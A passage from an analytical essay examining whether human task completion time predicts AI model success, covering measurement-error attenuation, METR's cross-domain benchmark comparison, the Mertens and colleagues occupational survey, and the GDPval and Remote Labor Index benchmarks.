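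Random uncertainty in the human times made the confidence intervals only 14% wider, presumably because errors on different tasks partly cancel out. An error in the same direction on every task wouldn't cancel out, and one as large as the spread between people would change time horizons by a factor of 2.3. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon could then be anywhere between 2 hours 20 minutes and 12 hours 15 minutes. An error this large is quite possible if, say, the people METR hires are consistently faster than the professionals readers have in mind.

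### Why random error flattens the slope

Random errors in recorded human times may largely cancel out in a horizon, but they flatten the slope of AI success against human time. This effect, called attenuation, makes human time look less closely related to AI difficulty than it is. Among the tasks with the longest recorded times in a suite, some really are that long, and others are shorter tasks on which somebody happened to be slow. The shorter tasks are easier, so models do better on this group than they would if every recorded time were correct. The opposite happens among the tasks with the shortest recorded times, so success falls less steeply as recorded time increases.

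The size of the effect follows from the formula for fitting a straight line. Let x be the logarithm of a task's true human time and e the random error, so that the recorded value is x + e. Suppose the log-odds of success fall by b for each unit of x. The fitted slope is the covariance of the outcome with the recorded value, divided by the variance of the recorded value. (Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is, and covariance measures how far two sets of numbers move together.) Because the error has nothing to do with x or with the outcome, it adds nothing to the covariance, which has a size of b × variance(x). But it does add to the variance of the recorded value, which becomes variance(x) + variance(e). Dividing one by the other gives

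measured slope = b × variance(x) / (variance(x) + variance(e))

The measured slope is the true slope multiplied by the share of the variance that is not due to measurement error. This is exact for a straight line and approximate for a logistic curve.

METR's estimates give the error in a guessed time a standard deviation of 1.05 in natural logarithms, so its variance is 1.10. If about two thirds of the tasks in a set have true times within a factor of two of the middle one, the standard deviation of their true log times is 0.69 and the variance is 0.48. True differences between tasks then account for 0.48 / (0.48 + 1.10), or 30%, of the variance in measured log times. Under the formula, a true slope of 0.6 per doubling becomes a measured slope of 0.18.

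The table repeats the calculation for timed attempts, whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.78, and for a much wider set of tasks. The true slope is 0.6 in every case.

| Source of the human time | Two thirds of tasks within 2× of the middle | Two thirds of tasks within 10× of the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Average of four timed attempts | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| One timed attempt | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| One guess | 0.18 | 0.50 |

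On the wide set, even guesses preserve most of the slope, because the differences between tasks are much larger than the errors. On the narrow set, guesses lose 70% of the slope. A flat slope outside software could therefore mean that human time hardly matters or that the time measurements were poor. Either could explain the very flat slope on Mertens and colleagues' occupational tasks.

A narrow range of task lengths makes the relation between human time and difficulty harder to detect, even when every time is exact. The slope stays the same, but other influences on difficulty account for more of the variation between tasks. Suppose these influences have a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds. With a true slope of 0.6, human time would correlate with difficulty at about 0.80 on the wide set of tasks and only 0.37 on the narrow one. If the human times for the narrow set were also guesses,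 the correlation would fall to 0.20, and a researcher with a few dozen tasks could easily miss it.

METR's original software tasks range from about one second to 30 hours of human time, or almost 17 doublings, while AIME questions span a little more than two doublings before the correction for failures. Human time would also predict difficulty less well in software if the tasks covered a short range. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between about 2 and 30 minutes, and a software benchmark limited to that stretch would have shown almost no relation between human time and difficulty.

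Researchers can correct for random error, but not very precisely. METR tried SIMEX, a method that adds extra random error to the human times, records how the horizon changes, and extrapolates backwards to estimate the horizon with no error. This lowered the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. When METR used one slope for all models, the reduction was only 6%. For models before Claude Opus 4.5, the correction made little difference to the 50% horizon. The method also depends on knowing how much error the times already contain. When METR added about as much error as it thought was already there, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes stayed the same and sometimes more than doubled.

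## How well does time predict success on benchmarks in other fields?

Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng published METR's comparison across domains in July 2025. They ran no new experiments and used nine existing benchmarks for which they could estimate human times and find public scores for many leading models. Their main finding was that horizons on science questions, contest mathematics and programming all fell between about 50 and 200 minutes, and doubled every two to six months. Those values are now out of date, but the study is still useful because they checked, where the data allowed, whether human time predicted success at all.

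### The fit and the exclusion rule

METR used the same logistic curve as for its software tasks, with an extra term for guessing. If c is the chance of guessing the right answer,

success = c + (1 − c) × logistic(slope × (log₂ of the horizon − log₂ of the human time))

The chance of guessing correctly, c, is 0.25 for a question with four options, so a model at its horizon scores 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%. For the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, c is 1/1000, and for other questions with free answers it is zero. Without c, lucky guesses on the longest questions would make the slope look flatter than it is.

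METR considered human time too weak a predictor if more than half of the models on a benchmark had a slope under 0.25 per doubling. At a slope of 0.25, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours would still succeed at 38% of eight-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be under three minutes.

METR's main analysis excludes benchmarks that failed this test, along with a few individual models whose slopes were under 0.25. That makes sense for a chart of horizons, since a horizon means little when the slope is so flat. But the chart isn't evidence that human time predicts success in every field, because METR removed the cases where it doesn't.

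### Benchmarks that cannot test the relation

For several benchmarks, METR had only one overall percentage score per model. A single score cannot determine both a horizon and a slope, so METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and looked for the horizon that would give the observed score.

Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of 5-minute, 20-minute and 80-minute tasks, and a model succeeds at half of the tasks of each length. Task length has no effect on success, so the true slope is zero. METR's method would use only the overall score of 50% and give a horizon of 20 minutes. If a later model succeeded at 70% of the tasks of each length, the horizon would more than triple to 66 minutes, even though length still had no effect.

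The table sorts the benchmarks outside software engineering by the data METR had.

| Data for each model | Benchmarks | Can they test the relation? |
|---|---|---|
| Results on single questions | GPQA Diamond (science), Mock AIME (contest mathematics) | Yes |
| Scores for easy, medium and hard groups, or for short, medium and long videos | LiveCodeBench (contest programming), Video-MME (questions about videos) | Roughly |
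| One overall score | MATH (school competition mathematics), OSWorld and WebArena (computer use), RLBench (robot-arm tasks) | No |
| Average distance between human takeovers | Tesla's self-driving software | No |

Even for the benchmarks in the first two rows, the test of whether time predicts success is only as reliable as the human times. The times for Mock AIME, for instance, are assumed rather than measured.

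For driving, METR converted distances into human time by assuming speeds of 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways, then multiplied the average time between takeovers by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. A car that averages 100 minutes between takeovers would have a 50% chance of driving for 69 minutes without one. This half-life formula assumes a constant failure rate, and therefore that longer drives are harder.

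METR also tried the overall-score method on benchmarks where it had more detailed data. On its own software tasks, the method's horizons were usually within 25% of the original ones, but the assumed slope had come from those same tasks. On LiveCodeBench, where the fitted slope is much steeper than the assumed 0.6, the method greatly overestimated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini.

### Science questions and saturation

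GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Two experts recorded a time for each question, and METR used the average. Human time seemed to predict success well for GPT-4 Turbo, a fairly weak model on this benchmark, but poorly for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong one. METR warns that the benchmark has few questions and a narrow range of times, so the data are noisy and could fit other patterns too.

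On METR's software tasks, LiveCodeBench and Mock AIME, the slope of success against human completion time was about the same for stronger and weaker models. On GPQA Diamond, the slope flattened as models approached the highest possible score. Label noise, meaning questions with a wrong answer key or no clear answer, could explain this. METR raised this possibility for o3-mini, which had a long time horizon and a flat slope, but did not test it.

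A small amount of label noise could produce the whole pattern. Suppose a benchmark has 10-minute and 160-minute questions, the true slope is 0.6 for every model, and 5% of the questions are faulty, so that correct answers to them are marked wrong. The table leaves out the effect of guessing.

| Model | True success at 10 and 160 minutes | Recorded success at 10 and 160 minutes | Measured slope |
|---|---|---|---|
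| Weak | 80% and 27% | 76% and 25% | 0.56 |
| Strong | 98% and 82% | 93% and 78% | 0.34 |
| Very strong | 99.8% and 98% | 95% and 93% | 0.08 |

The weak model fails so many sound questions that the faulty ones hardly affect its results. Most of the very strong model's failures are on faulty questions, which are just as common among short questions as long ones. So its measured slope would fall well below METR's cutoff, even though difficulty increases with question length as much for it as for the other models.

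A similar problem affects METR's software tasks, where occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve. One alternative in METR's March 2026 note caps the predicted success rate at 99.5%, partly because people also fail trivial tasks about once in 100 to 200 attempts.

Better time labels won't help predict success on a benchmark if none of its tasks are hard for the best models. This is now true of the cybersecurity tasks used by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI limits how much text a model can process on each task, and reports that without this limit, success rates are so high that it cannot calculate time horizons.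 AISI would need longer tasks to test whether human time still predicts failure.

### Questions about videos

Video-MME consists of questions about videos up to an hour long, and METR used the length of each video as the human time. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of the questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos between 30 minutes and an hour. If the typical lengths in these groups are one minute and 45 minutes, the slope is about 0.15 per doubling. METR calculated that the model's success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes, and left Video-MME out of its main analysis.

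Other video benchmarks gave similar results. On LongVideoBench, GPT-4o's score dropped by only 10% between the shortest and longest videos, and models usually did worse on videos of 8 to 15 seconds than on those of 15 to 60 seconds. A narrow range of lengths can't explain this, because the videos run from 8 seconds to an hour, which is almost nine doublings.

Most of a long video may be irrelevant to the question, so METR also tested whether the length of the relevant part matters. It ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 of the 12,129 questions in *CG-Bench* (2024), which are about videos averaging 27 minutes and have labels marking the parts needed to answer them. Each time the relevant part doubled in length, the success rate fell by 0.87 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3. In log-odds, that is a fall of roughly 0.04 per doubling, and only about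 0.1 at the steep end of the interval.

METR's run probably used only the relevant clips, so the models would not have had to find them in the whole video. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.7% in that run, and *CG-Bench* reports that it scores 48.3% with only the clips and 33.4% with the whole video. That drop suggests that searching a whole video makes the questions harder. But the whole videos are about 70 times as long as the clips, so the slope is still only about 0.1 per doubling of length.

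METR's explanation is that a longer video does not require more steps to answer a question. One *CG-Bench* question, for example, is who ate the orange jelly. Once a model has found that scene, answering takes the same steps whether the video lasts ten minutes or an hour. In Mertens and colleagues' derivation, this corresponds to a γ close to zero.

Some of the small decline on longer videos may come from missing information. Models usually receive a limited number of still frames from a video. In *CG-Bench*'s main test, GPT-4o received 128 frames however long the video was, so in a long video the moment that answers the question may fall between two frames. People who watched the full videos answered 90% of the questions correctly, but people who saw only 128 frames answered 60% correctly.

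How much of a video a model needs to see depends heavily on the questions. *Video-Index* (2026), a comparison of video benchmarks, found that increasing the number of frames from 8 to 128 raised accuracy from only 55% to 57% on CG-Bench, but from 20% to 46% on S-EMBER.

Tests from 2026 also show that video length has a small and uneven effect. *DataVista* (2026) tested 19 models on videos that present data, with and without subtitles. *VLX-VR* (2026) introduced a model for answering questions about videos and tested it on the MINERVA benchmark.

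| Test | Accuracy on shorter videos | Accuracy on the longest videos |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on *DataVista*, no subtitles | 68.3% (up to 3 minutes) | 59.4% (over 9 minutes) |
| GPT-5 on *DataVista*, with subtitles | 68.3% (up to 3 minutes) | 66.9% (over 9 minutes) |
| VLX-VR on MINERVA | 78.7% (5–15 minutes) | 74.8% (over 30 minutes) |

Subtitles removed most of GPT-5's decline on longer videos, so those videos seem to have been harder mainly because the model lacked the spoken information. VLX-VR was most accurate on videos of 15 to 30 minutes, at 83.4%, so its accuracy did not fall steadily with length.

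All these results use video length, which is a poor measure of human completion time. Someone with a video player can skip through an hour-long video and find the answer in a few minutes. METR acknowledges this and says measured human times might predict difficulty better, but it found none to test. The results are strong evidence against using video length to measure difficulty, but weaker evidence against using human time.

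### Programming problems and freelance jobs

Model success falls much more steeply with human completion time on LiveCodeBench than on METR's software tasks. However, METR's times for easy, medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems are based on one researcher's rule of thumb, so the fit mainly shows that models fail more often on problems labelled hard.

The slope depends on those assumed times. METR calculates that hard LiveCodeBench problems would have to take about 40 times as long as easy ones for the benchmark to have the same slope as its software tasks. That slope is 0.6 per doubling of time, which implies a gap of about 3.2 in log-odds between easy and hard problems. METR assumes that hard problems take only five times as long, or 2.3 doublings, so the same gap gives a slope of about 1.4. If hard problems actually took ten times as long, the slope would be about 1.0.

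METR thinks a factor of 40 is unlikely and suspects that hard problems are harder in ways other than length. That seems right for programming contests, where a difficult problem may need an unusual algorithm that takes only a few lines to write. Human time would still help predict success on such problems, but partly because it reflects how hard they are to figure out.

On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, a job's price did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 would succeed at it. This surprised METR, because the jobs require much the same skills as its own software tasks.

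Price may be a poor measure of hours. A client might pay a lot for a quick repair to a payment system, and little for a tedious change that few users will notice. Even if price followed hours on average, this variation would flatten the slope. Timing people on a sample of the jobs would show whether human time predicts success where price does not. Until someone does that, SWE-Lancer is a reason to distrust price as a measure of human time, but it does not show that human time fails to predict success in freelance software work.

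### Slopes measured in 2026

More recent studies have found both steep and flat slopes outside METR's software tasks. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) fitted METR's curve to mathematics problems that people solve with the help of programming. The 50% and 80% horizons of the three strongest models they tested imply slopes of about 0.8 to 1.4 per doubling, compared with the 0.08 that Mertens and colleagues found on occupational tasks. On computer-use tasks, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) concludes that the trends from software carry over only partly.

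These estimates make METR's assumed slope of 0.6 hard to defend as a default for an untested field. Suppose a model scores 80% on a benchmark where every task takes 20 minutes and guessing is impossible. With a slope of 0.6, its horizon would be about 1 hour 40 minutes. With a slope of 1.4, it would be 40 minutes. With a slope of 0.08, it would be more than six years of continuous work, which suggests that the horizon isn't a meaningful measure when the slope is that low.

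In a related criticism, *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) argues that METR's comparison relies on rules of thumb for each benchmark and strong assumptions about how tasks are structured, and that this becomes more fragile as benchmarks become more varied and open-ended. Its method calibrates the relation between human time and model success on METR's tasks, then uses it to estimate human times from how often models succeed. This avoids timing people, but it cannot test whether the relation holds on a benchmark that has no human times.

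### When METR would not use a horizon

METR concludes that a time horizon may be the wrong measure when tasks that take people longer are not harder for models. It says an ordinary percentage score may be more informative on benchmarks like Video-MME. For SWE-Lancer, it suggests reporting the share of the available money a model earns or its success rate. To assess economic value, it suggests measuring how fast a model completes tasks or how much the model raises people's productivity.

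METR also says that its benchmarks cover only a small part of paid work, and mostly work that AI is relatively good at. Management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and the benchmarks test almost none of the skills that matter most in either.

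## How well does time predict success on written work across occupations?

A study by Mertens and colleagues at MIT's FutureTech research group covers a much larger share of paid work than METR's benchmarks do. Experienced workers judged AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. The first version, from March 2026, had about 17,000 ratings, and the July version has 60,845, covering 6,648 tasks. In both versions, longer tasks were only slightly harder for AI.

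### From job description to rated answer

The tasks come from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists what people do in each occupation. Many of its 18,786 tasks are physical, so Mertens and colleagues had GPT-4 pick out those where a language model could save at least 10% of the time, which left 11,768.

O*NET describes tasks only in general terms, such as preparing restaurant bills, so GPT-5 wrote concrete examples of each task, called instances. Each instance describes one realistic situation in about 150 words and includes all the information needed to answer it. GPT-5 screened out instances that needed anything other than text or relied on missing documents. The survey has used 12,078 instances so far.

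| Human time | Occupational task | What the instance asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Preparing restaurant bills | Three bills for a table of five, with two tax rates, a happy-hour discount and a gift card |
| 30 minutes | Helping students outside class | An outline of a 30-minute video call with a student who is revising an essay |
| 4 hours | Preparing project status presentations | 10–12 slides for a customer's executives on a software project that is running three weeks late |
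| 1 week | Developing the executive potential of junior employees | The design of a nine-month training programme at a manufacturer with 1,200 employees |

Forty-one AI models released between June 2023 and August 2025 wrote the answers, with five models assigned to each instance. Each answer could be up to 700 words long. The raters were US workers recruited through Prolific, an online survey platform, with at least six months' experience in the occupation. They first confirmed that the instance was realistic and typical of the task, then rated the five answers without being told that AI had written them.

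The ratings run from 1 to 9 and describe how a manager would see the answer. A 1 means somebody would have to start again, and a 4, 5 or 6 means the answer is useful after editing. A 7 means the answer is minimally sufficient as it stands, an 8 means it is average, and a 9 means it is superior. Mertens and colleagues count 7 or more as success, and 60% of the answers reached it.

The same worker reported how long the task would take, usually after reading the answers. Half of the reported times were under 2 hours 45 minutes, and 80% were between 30 minutes and 25 hours. Mertens and colleagues replaced about 43% of the data they first collected because workers had failed attention checks, rated everything nearly the same, or reported implausible times.

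### A clear trend that predicts little

A tenfold increase in human time lowers the log-odds of success by 0.27, a drop of 6.6 percentage points from the average success rate of 60%. Each doubling lowers the log-odds by 0.08, compared with about 0.6 on METR's software tasks.

The fitted curve gives a success rate of 65% for a 30-minute task and 54% for a 25-hour task. With METR's slope, a model whose 50% horizon was in the middle of that range would drop from 84% to 16% over the same fiftyfold increase in length.

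The trend is clear. Because there are so many ratings, the 95% confidence interval for the slope is narrow, at about 0.24 to 0.30 per tenfold increase in human time. But human time is a very weak predictor of whether a particular answer will pass. The pseudo-R², which measures how much better the curve predicts individual results than a constant guess of 60%, is about 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1.

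Averaging makes the relation look much stronger. When Mertens and colleagues divided the tasks into ten bands by length and averaged the results in each, human time accounted for 91% of the variation between bands. With 100 narrower bands, it accounted for 37%. Averaging over a wide band removes most of the differences between tasks of similar length, which make a single result so hard to predict.

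A stricter standard does not make the slope steeper. For models with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the slope per tenfold increase is 0.32 when success means a rating of at least 7, 0.30 when it means at least 8, and 0.25 when it means a 9. So the slope isn't flat simply because success was defined as "minimally sufficient" work.

In its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic found that Claude's success rate in actual use is also lower on tasks that take humans longer. This supports the existence of a trend, but usage data are a poor guide to how steep it is, because people may not give a model the long tasks they expect it to fail.

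### Slopes by job family

O*NET groups occupations into job families. The table gives the March results for the 14 families with more than 250 ratings. A slope smaller than its margin of error is not distinguishable from zero.

| Job family | Ratings | Success rate | Slope per tenfold (95% margin) | Slope per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 485 | 69% | 0.93 (±0.53) | 0.28 |
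| Architecture and engineering | 580 | 53% | 0.45 (±0.35) | 0.14 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 1,035 | 55% | 0.41 (±0.24) | 0.12 |
| Management | 1,920 | 53% | 0.31 (±0.20) | 0.09 |
| Education and libraries | 1,615 | 60% | 0.28 (±0.27) | 0.08 |
| Computing and mathematics | 1,955 | 56% | 0.25 (±0.18) | 0.08 |
| Community and social service | 720 | 62% | 0.25 (±0.31) | 0.08 |
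| Sales | 855 | 63% | 0.25 (±0.29) | 0.08 |
| Business and finance | 1,475 | 57% | 0.20 (±0.24) | 0.06 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 1,395 | 66% | 0.20 (±0.24) | 0.06 |
| Life, physical and social science | 595 | 52% | 0.18 (±0.31) | 0.05 |
| Office and administration | 1,865 | 63% | 0.17 (±0.20) | 0.05 |
| Healthcare support | 475 | 64% | 0.12 (±0.45) | 0.04 |
| Food preparation and serving | 835 | 66% | 0.01 (±0.33) | 0.00 |

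By July, with three and a half times as many ratings, the steepest slope in any family was 0.39 per tenfold increase in time, or 0.12 per doubling, so the 0.93 for personal care was probably a fluke of a small sample. The extra data also reduced the share of families whose slopes were indistinguishable from zero from about three quarters to about half.

The steepest July slope is less than half the 0.25 per doubling that METR required to calculate a time horizon. Under that rule, METR would leave out every job family in this survey.

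The most surprising result is that computing and mathematics look like any other office work in the survey, even though METR found its steep slope in software. This may be because the survey contains a different kind of computing task. In one instance, a systems administrator has to plan a 60–90 minute training session on new login software for 25 staff. Unlike most programs, a plan like this can still be useful if one part is weak. The gap between the two results therefore seems to depend more on the form of the task than on its field.

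Some of the overall slope comes from differences between occupations. When Mertens and colleagues compared only tasks within the same occupation, the slope fell from 0.24 to 0.17 per tenfold increase in task time (both adjusted for the raters' age, education and similar characteristics). Perhaps occupations with longer tasks also have tasks that are harder for AI in other ways. But random errors in the reported times would also flatten the slope more within an occupation, because task lengths vary less there.

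### How the curve moves as models improve

Mertens and colleagues call a steep success curve a "crashing wave" and a flat one a "rising tide". When the curve is steep, improving models quickly go from failing most tasks near the horizon to succeeding at most of them, while their success rates on much shorter and much longer tasks hardly change. When the curve is flat, success rates rise by a few points on tasks of every length.

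The table shows success rates calculated from the July fits. One fit compares models released before 2025 with later ones, and the other compares models by size.

| Human time | Released before 2025 | Released in 2025 | Up to 100 billion parameters | Over 100 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 60% | 68% | 60% | 70% |
| 2 hours 45 minutes | 55% | 64% | 56% | 64% |
| 25 hours | 48% | 57% | 51% | 57% |

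Newer models did better by about the same amount at every length. In log-odds, the slopes of the two groups differ by only 0.006 per tenfold increase, with a standard error of 0.025. This is a parallel shift: the curve moves up without becoming steeper or flatter. Among the leading models of each quarter, the odds of success rose by about 50% a year, again with no detectable change in slope. (On a curve this flat, a small rise in success corresponds to a huge increase in task length, so Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress in success rates.)

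Larger models have a bigger advantage on short tasks than on long ones. Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks may require extra training in combining steps. Even so, the slope for the larger models is only about 0.10 per doubling.

The parallel shift suggests that saturation alone does not explain the flat slope. On GPQA Diamond, the slope flattened as models approached the highest possible score. Here, success rates are far from 100%, and stronger models do not have flatter slopes than weaker ones.

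### Short tasks, pooled models and selection

METR's suite includes tasks that take a few seconds, which almost every recent model can do. The survey has very few tasks under ten minutes. To test whether this explains the difference, Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's data without the shortest tasks. The slope changed only from 1.08 to 0.99 per tenfold increase in task time. They also found that success in their own survey declines just as gradually among the longer tasks.

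The slope of 1.08 is about 0.33 per doubling of completion time, roughly half of METR's usual 0.6. It is probably lower because Mertens and colleagues fitted one curve to all the models together, while METR averages the slopes of separate curves. If one model's success rate falls sharply at one minute and another's at one hour, a single curve fitted to both will fall gradually.

The same pooling hardly flattened the slope in the survey. When Mertens and colleagues allowed each model its own overall success level, the slope rose only from 0.24 to 0.25. When they fitted each model separately, the curves were not generally steeper. Pooling matters less here because the survey's models differ much less in their success rates than METR's, which range from nearly useless to very capable.

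The order in which raters saw the answers made some difference. The slope is 0.36 for the early ratings, when the order was fixed, and 0.24 for the later ones, when it was random. Correcting the early ratings gives an overall slope of 0.26, which does not change the conclusion.

Task selection is harder to rule out. GPT-4 filtered out about 7,000 O*NET tasks on which it estimated that a language model would save little or no time. Most were probably physical, but some may have been long intellectual tasks that seemed too hard for AI. Removing those would make the remaining long tasks look easier. The 10% threshold is low, which limits this effect, but the slope applies only to work that a language model seemed able to help with.

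### How much error is in the reported times?

Random errors in human times flatten the measured slope. This survey is especially prone to these errors because nearly every instance has a time from only one worker, who estimated it rather than doing the task.

Mertens and colleagues answer this objection with a simulation. They start with the slope of 1.08 from METR's data, add random errors to their own reported times, and increase the errors until the fitted slope falls to 0.27. This takes a median error of a factor of 5.5, so half of the times would be wrong by more than that. They call such an error implausibly large and conclude that bad time estimates are unlikely to explain the flat slope.

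The simulation treats the reported times as correct and calculates how much additional error would flatten the slope. The error already in the reported times is what matters instead, and much less of it is enough to flatten the slope.

By the attenuation formula, a true slope of 1.08 would appear as 0.27 only if real differences between tasks made up just a quarter of the variance in the times used for the fit. The range containing the middle 80% of the reported times implies that their natural logarithms have a standard deviation of about 1.53 and a variance of about 2.33.

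- If the reported times are exact, all of the 2.33 is real. The added errors need three times that variance, or 7.0, which corresponds to a median error of a factor of 5.9. This is close to the simulation's 5.5.
- If the errors are already in the reported times, the 2.33 includes them. They need to make up three quarters of it, or 1.75, which corresponds to a median error of only about 2.4.

The table shows what the survey's true slope would be if its reported times contained errors of various sizes. For comparison, the figures in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), which estimated timing errors in software, imply a median error of about 1.7 for a single timed attempt and 2.0 for a guess.

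| Median error already in the reported times | Share of variance that is real | True slope per tenfold | True slope per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 1.7× (one timed attempt at a METR task) | 74% | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 2.0× (a guess for a METR task) | 53% | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| 2.44× | 25% | 1.08 | 0.33 |
| 2.6× | 14% | 1.9 | 0.58 |

If the workers estimated about as well as METR's guessers, the true slope is roughly twice the measured one, but still well below METR's cutoff. Slightly larger errors could explain the whole gap between the survey and METR's software tasks. Nobody has measured how accurate the workers' estimates are, so this remains possible.

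The errors may not be that large. If the median error were 2.44, the middle 80% of the true times would cover only a sevenfold range, compared with a fiftyfold range in the reported times. That seems narrow for tasks that include both adding up restaurant bills and designing a training programme. Careless answers do not seem to be the main problem, since the slope is 0.267 among workers who passed all four attention checks and 0.272 among those who failed one. This comparison does not show whether careful workers misjudged the time.

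Reading the answers first might also have affected the time estimates, since a task can seem quicker once somebody has seen it done. Mertens and colleagues report a slope of 0.26 using only estimates that raters gave before reading the answers, which would suggest that the order hardly matters. But they list this result for all 60,845 ratings, and they describe asking for times beforehand only in a pilot that supplied 0.6% of the data, so it is unclear where the other estimates came from.

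Errors in the ratings, which the simulation leaves out, would flatten the slope further. The median rating is 7, right at the boundary of success, so a one-point disagreement can turn a pass into a failure. If workers wrongly rejected one in five good answers and wrongly accepted one in five bad ones, differences in the recorded success rate would be only 60% as large as the true differences. The true slope would then be about 0.48 per tenfold increase in time, before correcting for errors in the times. If those errors were also as large as METR guesses, the true slope would be about 0.92, or 0.28 per doubling. The one-in-five rate is only an assumption, but the calculation shows that two moderate sources of error could together account for most of the gap.

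### Short answers to long tasks

The reported time does not always measure the work the model is asked to do. In the tutoring example, the reported 30 minutes is also the length of the video call, but the model only has to outline the call. The training programme takes a person a week, presumably including time to consult managers and work out a budget. The model writes at most 700 words about it, the same limit as for the restaurant bills.

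A person might need 20 minutes to write 700 words for one instance and two hours for another. The true range of human times for the work the models actually did could therefore be quite narrow, which makes the larger errors in the table above more believable. These errors would be partly systematic, since workers would overstate the time most for tasks with a lot of work beyond the written answer.

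The limit also leaves little room for the long chains of dependent steps that should make long tasks hard. Mertens and colleagues also instructed GPT-5 to produce situations that a good answer could cover in three pages, so the survey's design may have flattened the slope. However, the limit could also have made the slope steeper if workers gave low ratings to answers too thin for a week's work. Repeating part of the survey without the limit would show which effect is larger.

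Putting all the necessary information in the prompt removes another source of difficulty. A real project manager would have to find out why two systems disagree about how much of the project is complete, but the prompt for this instance contains both figures and a request for an explanation. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) notes that METR's tasks are self-contained too, so this alone cannot account for the difference from METR's result. But an AI agent on a METR task still has to search through files, run programs and deal with the results, while in the survey it reads a paragraph and writes a reply.

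Workers also judged the answers without using them, which probably makes failures on long tasks harder to notice. In one answer, a model split a starter that cost $6 after a discount between two bills, but charged $6 on each. Anyone who adds up the bills can see the mistake. In another instance, the task is to write a weekend staff schedule for a hotel, and one highly rated answer has 35 entries totalling 514 hours, within the limit of 760. Checking that total takes several minutes, and checking everyone's rest periods takes longer. A flaw in the nine-month training programme might not show until the programme had started.

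If raters miss more failures on longer tasks, the measured slope of success against task length will be too flat. Suppose the true success rate is 70% on ten-minute tasks and 40% on week-long ones, and raters notice 90% of the failures on the short tasks but only 60% on the long ones. They would record success rates of 73% and 64%, which would hide two thirds of the true fall in log-odds.

MIT FutureTech's announcement, *New MIT research overturns prior view*, mentions findings that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. The figures are not directly comparable because the tasks are different. A freelance client also needs a finished product that works, while a rater in the survey only has to find a short answer acceptable.

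The most useful follow-up would be to time workers as they write the same 700-word answers, and to have several other workers check each AI answer in detail before rating it. This would measure both kinds of error directly and show whether human time is a weak predictor of success on this kind of writing or the survey's measurements were too rough to tell.

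## What happens on professional deliverables?

A professional deliverable, such as a floor plan, a sales presentation or a product video, can consist of several finished files, whereas the raters in Mertens and colleagues' survey judged answers of up to 700 words. In two large benchmarks, evaluators open the files and compare them with a professional's. Models do worse on the longer tasks in OpenAI's GDPval, but not on the longer projects in the Remote Labor Index.

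### Does success fall with length?

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) covers 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often reference files, and a deliverable made by an expert. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives the example of a supervisor at a private investigation firm who has to turn two field reports into a report on an insurance claim.

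The professionals reported how long each task takes in real life, and other people from the same occupation checked the figures. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI has made public, the median is 5 hours and the range is from half an hour to 100 hours. (The paper gives the average for these tasks as 9.5 hours in one place and 6.7 in another.)

Experts from the occupation grade a model by comparing its deliverable with the human one, without knowing which is which. The best model in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham. Current models would probably do better, but OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists other tests of professional work and no GDPval score.

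Models won most often on tasks of up to two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. Patwardhan and colleagues show this in a chart but give no slope or margin of error. The fall could have causes other than task length. Longer tasks may more often require file types that models handle badly, and an expert who spends 20 hours on a deliverable may be harder to beat than one who spends two.

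*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 existing projects, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork. They include work in animation, 3D modeling, architecture, audio, graphic design and data analysis. In one project, the client supplies pictures of earbuds and wants five short product animations and the 3D models used in them. The freelancer reported spending 60 hours on it.

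The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633. Three evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's files as the commissioned work. In October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. The newest results, in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, are 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

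The Center for AI Safety also plotted these three models' pass rates against the freelancers' hours. The curves are flat or rise slightly, and the center concludes that a time horizon does not suit this benchmark. The models still cannot transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which are quick tasks for a skilled person, but they finish in minutes some digital art and coding that takes a person hours.

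### How much the flat curve can rule out

Fable 5's score corresponds to about 38 successful projects out of 240, and freelancers gave times for only 84% of the projects. With so few successes, a flat curve could be due to chance, so it helps to work out how steep the true slope could be given these data.
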